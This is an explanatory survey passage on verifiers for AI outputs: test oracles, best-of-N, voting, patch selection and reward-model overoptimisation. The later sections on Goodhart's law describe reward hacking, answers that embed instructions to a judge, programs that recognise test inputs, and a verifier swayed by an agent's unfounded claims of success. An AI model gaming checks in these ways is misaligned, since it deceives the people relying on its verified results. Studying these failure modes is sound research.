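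Agichtein and colleagues tried four ways of correcting their programs using labelled errors, but none improved agreement on other passages. They suspect that corrections fitted to a few errors don't generalise. AutoPyVerifier improves its sets in the same way, though with more labelled answers, and it lacks the held-out test that would show whether its edits generalise better.

Some errors occur because the programs use word patterns to test meaning. For a query about cold bridging, in which heat escapes through gaps in a wall's insulation, every program searched for a phrase such as "thermal bridge". One passage explained the effect without any of those phrases, so the programs gave it 0 out of 3, while the human assessor and Sonnet both gave it 2.

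*Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) tested programs on a less precise task, choosing the better of two answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs, each of which scores an answer on a quality such as logical coherence. The team used 500 examples to select the best programs and weight their votes, then tested them on up to 5,000 separate examples from each of five datasets. The programs chose correctly 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5. They ran about as fast as ordinary code, while GPT-5 judged one pair every ten seconds.

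Huang and colleagues also showed that an edit can improve one measure of a fault and worsen another. Adding rich formatting to one of two equally good answers changed the programs' verdict 23.1% of the time. After a coding agent removed the programs' bonuses for lists and headings, this fell to 13.7%, but the formatted answer's win rate rose from 48.9% to 53.3%.

*AutoVerifier* (2026) is separate from AutoPyVerifier and has a stricter design. It uses 5,000 examples to turn recurring errors by answer checkers into code modules, then freezes the code and tests it on four other benchmarks.

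The quality of a learned program depends on the model that writes it and the software around that model. When Agichtein and colleagues replaced Opus 5.5 with an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, agreement on their pilot collection fell from 0.653 to 0.344. *Veritas* compared how well different agent harnesses, the programs that let a model use tools and work in steps, write verifiers. With the same model in each, the harnesses' scores for verifier quality ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 on one benchmark.

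### Slow programs that check fast ones

An older method, *ALGO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), avoids labels in contest programming, where a solution must be fast as well as correct. The obvious program, which tries every possibility, is often easy to write but far too slow to submit. A model can write that slow program and use its outputs to check faster candidates.

One problem in ALGO gives a list of mechanics and a number of cars. A mechanic of rank r takes r × n² minutes to repair n cars, all the mechanics work at once, and the program must find the shortest time in which they can repair every car. For ranks 4, 2, 3 and 1 and ten cars, the answer is 16 minutes, with four cars for the mechanic of rank 1 and two for each of the others. The slow program finds this by trying every way of dividing the cars. A fast candidate that assigned cars by a simple rule gave a different answer,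 so ALGO rejected it. Another candidate, based on binary search, agreed with the slow program and passed the contest website's tests.

ALGO builds a verifier for each problem in two steps. The model first writes the slow program, called a reference oracle, and retries until the program passes the examples in the problem statement. It then writes a second program that generates random small inputs. ALGO runs the oracle and each candidate on these inputs and compares the outputs. Any input on which the outputs differ can go back to the model as feedback.

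The method relies on the slow program being easier to get right than the fast one. In 2023, ChatGPT's slow programs were correct on 88.5% of 35 recent LeetCode problems, and its fast programs on 41.2%. On CodeContests, a harder set, the figures were 72.0% and 7.9%. On HumanEval, where speed matters little, the slow programs had no advantage (70.1% against 72.5%).

ALGO's tests were also better for choosing among candidate programs. A program chosen at random from 20 ChatGPT candidates solved 4.4% of the CodeContests problems, and one chosen using ALGO's tests solved 12.0%. When ChatGPT wrote the tests' expected outputs directly, the chosen program solved 6.8%. Current models achieve far higher pass rates, but the comparison shows the value of computing an expected output instead of having the model guess it.

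On CodeContests, ALGO's verdicts matched the official ones 94.8% of the time, even though more than a quarter of its oracles were wrong, probably because most candidate programs were wrong too. A faulty oracle's output differs from nearly every program's, so ALGO rejects nearly all of them, which is usually the right verdict when most are wrong. If a stronger model wrote the candidates, the same oracle would cause many more wrong verdicts, because many of the rejected programs would be correct.

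ALGO and AutoPyVerifier suit different tasks. An ALGO oracle computes the right output for a new input, so it can expose an error that no labelled example contains, but each problem needs its own oracle. AutoPyVerifier produces one set of checks for a whole benchmark and works on tasks where no program could compute the answer, such as following an instruction about writing style. But it needs labelled examples, and its checks can only detect signs of quality learned from them.

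An oracle can only produce outputs for inputs small enough for it to finish. In one example from *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which uses ALGO's method to create tests for training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a slow program whose outputs were all correct on strings of up to 10 characters. The problem allows strings of up to 200,000 characters, so those tests can't show whether a candidate is fast enough or fails only on long inputs.

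An oracle also doesn't show that a test input is legal under the problem's rules. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) therefore runs each selected input through several other accepted solutions and discards it if any of them crashes or gives a different output. Even full agreement doesn't prove that the input is legal, because the solutions all passed the same official tests and may share a bug that those tests missed.

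## Choosing among sampled answers by filtering and reranking

A verifier, whether a neural network or a short program, is easiest to use on answers that a model has already written. There are several ways to choose which answer to submit, and they can lead to different choices.

The correct answer to the earlier problem about Tim's cable package is $34. In this invented example, a model writes seven solutions and a verifier scores them as follows.

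| Final answer | Solutions | Verifier's scores | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $42 | 4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.0 |
| $34 (right) | 2 | 0.8, 0.7 | 1.5 |
| $40 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting submits the most common answer, $42, without using the verifier. Best-of-N submits the answer of the highest-scoring solution, $40. Verifier-weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and submits the one with the highest total, $34. Filtering drops every solution that scores below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, three solutions remain, and a random pick among them is right two times in three.

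Weighted voting has the advantage here because it uses both how often the model reaches an answer and how good each solution looks, so one overrated solution can't decide the result. In *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025), it beat majority voting and best-of-N on AIME problems once there were eight or more samples, though only with small models (1.5 billion parameters).

Any kind of voting needs answers that can match. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so voting is nearly useless for code. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 programs for each contest problem and submitted the most common one. That program was correct for 2.6% of the problems, although at least one of the 64 was correct for 20.7%.

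### Coverage

That 20.7% is the coverage, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct. It caps what any verifier can achieve, since a verifier can't choose an answer that the model never wrote. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, coverage is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

This holds for one task at a time, and using an average p for a whole benchmark gives a coverage estimate that is far too high. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would give 96% coverage. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

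Researchers therefore estimate coverage separately for each problem and average the results. If c of n samples are right, the chance that k of them picked at random include at least one right answer is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two right answers in ten samples, three random picks include a right one 53% of the time.

Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, can keep rising long after selection has stopped improving. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem from the same Llama model. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried selecting answers by majority voting, best-of-N and weighted voting with a neural scorer, and the largest accuracy gain from any of these methods over that range was from 40.5%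 to 41.4%.

On the easier GSM8K problems, the rare right answers usually came from valid reasoning that a better verifier could detect, rather than from lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 right solutions to these problems and judged the reasoning valid in 96. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 were valid, and three of the other four came from a problem whose reference answer was wrong.

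### A random pick among accepted answers

How far can a pass-or-fail verifier close that gap? Let p be the share of samples that are correct, t the verifier's recall (also called the true positive rate), and f its false positive rate. Of N samples, about Npt are correct and accepted, and about N(1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The chance that a random pick among the accepted answers is correct, which is the verifier's precision, is therefore

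Npt / (Npt + N(1 − p)f) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

When right answers are rare, the accuracy of the final pick depends mostly on how many wrong answers the verifier accepts. Suppose 5% of samples are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 samples, it accepts 45 of the 50 right ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so a random pick from the accepted samples is right about 32% of the time. If the verifier accepted only 1% of wrong samples, that figure would rise to about 83%. If it instead accepted every right sample but still accepted 10% of wrong ones, the figure would rise only to 34%.

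N cancels out of the formula and affects only the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample, which Iyengar gives as 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the share of samples accepted. Multiplying this chance by the formula's result gives the chance of submitting a right answer.

| Samples | Coverage | Right answer submitted, f = 0.1 | Right answer submitted, f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
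| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% | 78% |
| 100 | 99% | 32% | 82% |

With few samples, the two verifiers do about equally well, because the main risk is that no sample is correct. By 50 samples, drawing more no longer improves the weaker verifier's results.

### Why resampling can't make up for a weak check

Sampling several times from a cheap model can resolve more issues for less money than sampling once from an expensive one, if tests are available to identify a correct answer. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 resolved 29.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 26.7% for $51. They counted an issue as resolved if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests, which a developer with a new bug wouldn't have.

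Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (earlier titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*) that this approach has a hard limit. They consider a developer who samples until an answer passes and submits that one. If samples are independent, the first accepted answer is as likely to be right as a random accepted one, so the same ceiling applies. If a strong model's accuracy in one attempt is higher than the accuracy of a weak model's accepted answers, the weak model can't catch up with any number of samples. In the example above, the weak model's ceiling is 32%, so a strong model that is right 40% of the time stays more accurate however many samples the weak model draws.

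To check whether this happens in practice, they used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and the much larger HumanEval+ suite as the ground truth. They drew at least 200 samples per task from each model. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, and many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

Iyengar's results seem to show the opposite. On the same tests, 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because they have different denominators. A strong model's wrong programs are often almost right, so more of them pass, but it writes far fewer wrong programs. If, for illustration, Vicuna were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, and the tests accepted every right program, an accepted program would be right 88% of the time for Vicuna and 97% for GPT-4o.

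So far we have treated a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues also considered cases where a wrong answer does harm, such as when a bug reaches users. They model tasks as either easy or hard. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy, and each program is correct 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and each program is correct 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. A program accepted on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third. The verifier is the same each time, but most easy tasks are finished after one attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average.

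In experiments with real samples, Stroebl and colleagues found that when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even with no penalty for computation. With smaller penalties for wrong programs, the best number was much higher for some models, and they couldn't explain the difference.

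These results come from old models on short exercises, so the exact numbers shouldn't be assumed to hold for current models. The ceiling, however, follows from arithmetic and applies whenever f is above zero. A proof checker such as Lean avoids it, but only with respect to the formal statement. Using the extra computation for a better verifier instead of more samples is another way to get past the ceiling.

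### What a graded score changes

A verifier that gives a score instead of a verdict allows the developer to take the highest-scoring answer instead of a random accepted one. N then matters again, because with more samples the winner tends to come from higher in the range of scores. If the scores fall into bands, Iyengar's formula for the accuracy of best-of-N is

Σ over bands b of (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) · c_b,

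where R_b is the share of all samples that score in band b or lower, R_(b−1) is the same share for the band below, and c_b is the share of samples in band b that are correct. The difference in brackets is the chance that the best of N samples lands in band b. As N grows, almost all of this weight moves to the top band, so the ceiling is the accuracy of the answers that the verifier likes best.

Picking the top-scoring answer can do much better than 32%. If p is still 0.05, and 20% of right answers and 0.1% of wrong ones score above 0.95, then about 91% of the answers scoring that high are right. However, 100 samples include at least one such answer only about two thirds of the time. If 5% of wrong answers score above 0.95 instead, only 17% of the answers scoring that high are right, and picking the top score does worse than picking at random from everything accepted. Larger samples are more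 likely to include the wrong answers that the verifier overrates most.

With real scorers, choosing the top-scoring answer can work better or worse than using a language model judge. Iyengar reused published scores from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, choosing the top-scoring answer gave 86 to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% when language model judges accepted or rejected the answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the top-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, while a single judge call was right 46 to 49% of the time.

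Best-of-N requires a verifier to rank answers to the same task correctly, which high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee. On SWE-bench Verified, a patch verifier gave higher scores to patches for easier issues. This tendency makes the verifier look more accurate across the whole benchmark but doesn't help it choose between two patches for the same issue. It scored a correct patch above an incorrect one 79% of the time when the two came from anywhere in the benchmark, and 75% of the time when both were for the same issue.

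Generative verifiers, which write out a check before judging, gave one of the larger gains from best-of-N. Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions to GSM8K test problems from Gemini 1.0 Pro, scored each with a verifier based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and submitted the highest-scoring one. Accuracy rose from 73.0% with one sample to 93.4%. This is a favourable case, because the model already solved most of the problems and the verifier had trained on similar ones. On the harder MATH problems, which were not in its training data, the same kind of verifier raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6%. With about five solutions per problem, it matched an ordinary classifier choosing among 32, although it wrote 32 checks for each solution.

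### Choosing among software patches

Patches for real software are harder to judge because the tests that would show whether they work usually don't exist yet. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of judging patches without those tests. They ran a 32-billion-parameter coding agent 26 times on each issue in SWE-bench Verified and had verifiers choose one patch. They then graded the chosen patch with the benchmark's hidden tests.

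One verifier was a testing agent, trained to explore the project and write a script of ten tests for the issue. A patch's score was the number of these tests it passed, or zero if it broke more of the project's existing tests than the other candidate patches did. The other verifier was a 14-billion-parameter model that judged patches without running code. Like SWE-RM, it read the full record of the coding agent's work (its trajectory) and estimated the probability that the patch was correct.

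| How the patch was chosen | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Model reading the trajectory | 42.8% |
| Generated and existing tests | 43.7% |
| Both | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice (coverage) | 64.4% |

Each verifier alone closed less than a third of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice among the sampled answers, but together they closed more than half of it.

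They work well together because they fail in different ways. The tests' main weakness is that they often tie right and wrong patches. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the top-ranked right and wrong patches, often because a test didn't reproduce the bug or was itself broken. A few tests passed wrong patches and failed right ones.

The trajectory reader rarely produces ties, but an agent's confidence can sway it. In one case it accepted a wrong patch after giving the most attention to the agent's claims of success, such as "Great! The fix works." When Jain and colleagues trained a reader on patches alone, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. They take this as a sign that the reader relies on the agent's thoughts more than on the code. But the trajectory also contains the output of commands the agent ran, so some of the drop may come from losing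 real evidence.

The hybrid first shortlists the patches that the reader ranks highest, then scores each one by adding the reader's probability to the number of tests passed. The probability is at most 1, so it mostly just breaks ties. For example, a patch that passes nine tests with a probability of 0.8 beats one that passes nine with 0.4 and one that passes seven with 0.95. Removing the shortlist lowered the result from 51.0% to 49.8%, probably because the shortlist keeps a bad test from raising a poor patch to the top. Using only the project's existing tests, without any written for the issue, gave 47.4%.

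Verifiers that don't run code have since improved. *SWE-World* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict a test report for each patch before scoring it. Using the model to choose among eight patches raised the share of issues resolved from 55.0% to 68.2%, while the trajectory reader from *R2E-Gym* reached 59.4% on the same patches. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent writes a list of criteria for the issue, and the verifier scores 16 patches against it. Choosing by these scores resolved 40.6% of issues with patches from one Qwen model and 54.2% with patches from another. Choosing by agent-written tests resolved 33.6% and 49.0%, barely better than picking the patch most like the others.

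Selection is still the weak point, at least with open verifiers. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports that these verifiers fell 15% short of the best possible result when choosing among 16 patches, and that the gap kept growing with more patches.

### Paying for verification

Checking answers can take more time or compute than sampling them. A large project's test suite may take minutes per patch, and generative verifiers need a lot of compute. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) finds that classifiers are more practical than generative verifiers at realistic compute budgets.

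A common way to save compute is to run a fast check on every candidate and a slower one on those that remain. Orlanski and colleagues measured this on contest problems. The figures below are for using a 1.5-billion-parameter neural scorer to choose among 64 programs from a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Procedure | Problems solved | Programs checked per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neural scorer alone | 6.3% | 23 |
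| Ten tests, then most common survivor | 17.1% | 121 |
| Ten tests, then neural scorer | 18.1% | 66 |
| All tests | 20.7% | 3 |

Across three benchmarks and two scorer sizes, combining ten tests with a scorer gave accuracy 8.26% lower, in relative terms, than the full test suite. On the contest problems, it cost $1.30 to $2.40 per 100,000 programs instead of $28.

Filtering also made the neural scorer more accurate, because the tests removed programs that it had ranked too high. Many of these had small faults, such as using ordinary division instead of whole-number division, the same error InCoder made in the base-conversion task. The two versions differ by one character, so they are almost identical as input to a network that only reads the code, but a single test can distinguish them. A syntax check helped little because it removed only about 1% of programs, and the scorer already ranked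 most of those low.

The table also shows that most of the improvement came from the ten tests. Replacing the vote with the neural scorer gained about one percentage point and at least doubled the compute. With a 14-billion-parameter generator, the gain was about two points. A scorer makes more sense where running even one test takes a lot of compute, as it often does in large projects, but Orlanski and colleagues tested only single-file programs. They also judged correctness by the full test suite, and Brown and colleagues found known correct solutions that failed the tests for 35 of 122 problems in this collection.

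Scores that take little compute can also decide the order in which a more compute-intensive verifier checks answers. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), this helped on mathematics even though the score ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about 60% of the time. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) applies extra checks only to the steps of a coding agent's work whose scores suggest they are needed. *LatentSift* (2026) filters candidates using the agent's internal states, so no other model has to reread the whole trajectory.

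Whether to draw more samples or run more checks depends on the verifier's mistakes. When Jain and colleagues increased the number of patches from 16 to 21, the hybrid's result rose from 47.6% to 48.4%. Five extra runs of the testing agent, which are usually much cheaper, raised it to 49.3%. But more checking helps only if the new checks make different mistakes. Iyengar compared one call to a random judge with a majority vote of nine calls. The vote added as much as 4.8 percentage points on GPQA but almost nothing on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

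Filtering can even make results worse. With only one patch per issue, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was nothing to replace the correct patches that the verifier rejected. The best policy in that experiment was to use no filter with one patch, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter filter with four or more.

Iyengar labels a small set of samples, estimates p, t and f for each kind of task, and calculates which mix of models, samples and checks should do best. On new tasks, the chosen mix came within 0.8 percentage points of the best one in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The estimates apply only to the models that produced the samples, so a developer who switches to a stronger generator has to label a new set.

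## Why selecting harder on a verifier's score can stop helping

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-N's tendency to pick overrated answers with the winner's curse in auctions. When bidders base their bids on their own estimates of an item's value, the winner has usually overestimated it and so pays too much.

### The winner's curse in numbers

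Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error unrelated to quality, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 100 scores averages √2 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of the highest score, 1.77, is quality and half is error.

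| Samples | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Best true quality available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The verifier has no bias on a typical answer, but it overrates the selected answer by more as N grows. More sampling still never hurts in this model, because the selected answer's true quality keeps rising, though more slowly than its score.

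Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove the general rule for normal distributions. If score and quality have correlation ρ, the expected quality of the top-scoring sample is ρ times that of the sample a perfect verifier would pick from the same set. For very large N, matching a perfect verifier's best of N takes about N^(1/ρ²) samples, which is about N² for the ρ of 0.71 here. At ordinary sizes it takes fewer than N², so matching a perfect verifier's best of 10 takes about 42 samples, not 100.

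The rule predicted little outside the normal distribution. On an artificial programming task, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32% of the perfect verifier's result with 4,096 candidates. Language model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 74% with 32 candidates, because they ranked the best answers well despite a poor overall fit.

### Errors with heavy tails

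The outcome changes if very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. If quality is still standard normal but the error follows a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has far more extreme values, the winner of two samples has an expected quality of 0.24. With 100 samples, the winning score is typically around 46, and the expected quality is about 0.06. With 1,000 samples, the expected quality is below 0.01, almost the same as the 0 expected from picking an answer at random.

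With normal errors, a very high score most likely comes from both good quality and a lucky error, since either alone would have to be extraordinarily large. With Cauchy errors, it more likely comes from one enormous error, which carries no information about quality. An answer that scores 10 then has an expected quality of 0.20, while one that scores 100 has an expected quality of 0.02. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows more generally that if the error has a thicker power-law tail than quality does, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores.

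A similar result holds for training. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider training that can move a model only a limited distance from its starting point. Relaxing that limit lets true quality rise without bound if the errors in the score are light-tailed, but if they are heavy-tailed, some models can score arbitrarily high while being no better than the original. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, but this doesn't show that verifiers in general do.

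Many verifiers output a probability between 0 and 1, so their errors are bounded. For these verifiers, the equivalent problem is that many wrong answers score near 1.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail under optimisation: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Selection alone can produce the first two.

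Regressional Goodhart is the winner's curse. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high score partly means choosing noise. For example, a neural scorer might rate two equally good programs differently because of their variable names, and best-of-N would then select partly on names. This happens with any noisy score, although when the errors are normally distributed it only slows the gains from selecting harder.

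In extremal Goodhart, the relation between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. Suppose longer answers were better throughout a verifier's training data, so it learned to reward length. This works for ordinary answers, but a rambling answer five times the usual length may get the highest score. Selection can pick such answers even if the model writes them only occasionally, and a test with few samples may not include any. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the sharp change in behaviour makes extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than the regressional kind.

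Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. For example, AutoPyVerifier checks code for words such as "probably", and deleting the word makes a program pass without fixing anything. Choosing among finished programs doesn't cause this failure, because nobody has altered them and the word is still evidence of a bad attempt. Repair and training can cause it, since both change what the model writes.

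In adversarial Goodhart, an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy, for example by writing a program that recognises the test inputs or an answer that contains instructions to the judge. Selection gives the model no incentive to do this, but if the model already writes such answers, even rarely, best-of-N will favour them.

Selection can do a lot of harm even when no one is trying to fool the verifier. Reddy M and Karmakar prompted a language model to write programs that would fool a judge, but this did not raise the judge's scores. When they instead looked for programs the judge overrated among existing samples that weren't written to fool it, they found gaps of 0.53 between the judge's score and the test results.

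### How true quality rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of this effect. It studies reward models, which are neural networks that learn from comparisons to score answers by human preference. Measuring overoptimisation would have taken huge numbers of human judgments, so the team replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 model's answers against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

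To compare different amounts of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the base model's. It is the average, over the answers the optimised system gives, of the natural logarithm of how many times as likely each answer has become. If every answer it gives is ten times as likely as before, the KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3.

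For best-of-N, the divergence follows from N alone. Rank all possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-N makes an answer at rank u more likely by a factor of N·u^(N−1), whose logarithm is log N + (N − 1) log u. The average of log u over the winners is −1/N, so

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula gives a divergence of 3.6 for 100 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000, so best-of-N moves away from the base model slowly as the number of samples grows. The formula is exact only if each possible answer is very unlikely. Otherwise it is an upper bound. If a model has just two answers, each with probability one half, the best of 100 is almost always the higher-scoring one. That answer becomes about twice as likely, so the true divergence is about log 2, or 0.69, rather than 3.6. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives tighter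 bounds for such cases.

Gao and colleagues defined distance as d = √KL and found that these curves fit the gold score R, measured from the base model's average:

- Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-N peaks at 1.0 when d = α/(2β) = 2, which takes about 150 samples. It falls to 0.95 at 1,000 samples and 0.66 at 60,000, while the proxy score keeps rising.

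The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Increasing the size of the model writing the answers from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the distance at which the gold score peaked.

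Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so KL divergence, which measures that distance, is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their gold scores were more similar at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Adding a penalty for distance from the base model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

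They attribute part of the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart and most of β to extremal Goodhart. This fits the example above, since independent normal noise can slow the rise in quality but can't reverse it. They think their models are too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warn that the curves might not hold for models capable of it.

The experiment is now old, and its gold standard is a reward model. The gold and proxy models shared an architecture and may share mistakes. If they do, the proxies would look safer than they are. The experiment also doesn't account for any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

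Later work has kept the general picture and changed the formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It found that performance grows roughly as

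√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K passes log M, up to a constant factor, optimising further gains nothing without more data. Doubling the useful amount of optimisation would take the square of the number of comparisons, for example 100 million instead of 10,000.

### The strictest threshold decides

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact theory for tasks with right and wrong answers. It starts from the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold varies. A lenient threshold accepts nearly everything and gives a point near the top right of the plot, while the strictest thresholds give points near the origin.

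With a large N, only the part of the curve near the origin matters. As before, p is the share of samples that are right. Let s be the slope of the curve at the origin, meaning how many times as likely a right answer is to pass the strictest thresholds as a wrong one. The accuracy of best-of-N then approaches

sp / (sp + 1 − p).

This is the previous section's formula for a random pick among accepted answers, applied at the strictest threshold. If 5% of samples are right and s is 50, accuracy approaches 72%. If s is 5, it approaches 21%. If s is 0.5, meaning a wrong answer is twice as likely as a right one to get the very highest scores, accuracy approaches 2.6%, which is worse than the 5% from taking one sample. Accuracy approaches 100% only if some threshold accepts right answers and no wrong ones.

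The area under the ROC curve, the usual summary of a verifier's quality, doesn't show whether selecting harder will keep helping. This area, A, is the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. If p is the chance that a sample is right, picking the higher-scoring of two samples instead of taking just one raises accuracy by exactly p(1 − p)(2A − 1). With p = 0.5 and A = 0.8, accuracy rises from 50% to 65%. With more samples, the curve's shape matters as well as its area, and in the limit of infinitely many samples, only its slope at the origin matters.

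A small trial therefore isn't enough to predict accuracy at large N. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any trial size, there are other verifiers that give almost the same results in the trial but whose accuracy goes to 0% or 100% as N grows. On one GSM8K question, several real verifiers gave nearly identical accuracy up to three samples and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters were equally accurate with few samples but differed with more.

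They also show that accuracy can fall with more samples, rather than level off, only if there is some range in which answers with higher scores are right less often. *Whether or Where?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for reward models. The tail of the scores determines whether a decline is possible, while the correlation between score and correctness determines the N at which it appears. Developers usually evaluate reward models on averages, which mostly reflect answers that best-of-N with a large N would never choose.

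Adding a filter before best-of-N doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that discard answers a safety filter rejects, then return the highest-scoring answer left. Unsafe answers that pass the filter can dominate the final choice if the scorer rates them highly, even when they are very rare and the filter and scorer are both accurate on average.

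### Hedging between the top answers

One remedy is to put less weight on the highest score. Soft best-of-N draws N samples and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is 0, every sample is equally likely to be picked, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N.

Best-of-N chose the overrated answer, $40, from the seven scored solutions to the problem about Tim's cable package. On the same solutions, soft best-of-N returns a right solution 46% of the time with λ = 5 and 13% of the time with λ = 20, compared with 29% for a random pick. Weighted voting did better, choosing the right answer, $34, every time, but soft best-of-N also works for code and essays, where answers rarely match.

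Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing λ or N. It requires a set of answers with both verifier scores and true quality ratings. It replaces each score with its percentile, calculates the expected true quality for any setting, and solves for the setting at which more optimisation stops helping.

The procedure relies on their theorem that, for any bounded true reward, true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or turns exactly once. That claim is too strong. Suppose an answer at score percentile u has true quality u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰, so quality falls among high scores but recovers at the very top. The expected quality of the top-scoring answer is then 0.41 with one sample, 0.52 with three, 0.17 with 100 and 0.51 with 1,000. Expected quality turns at most once as N grows if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. That condition may often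 be realistic, but a developer should compare results across the whole range of N rather than trust the first peak.

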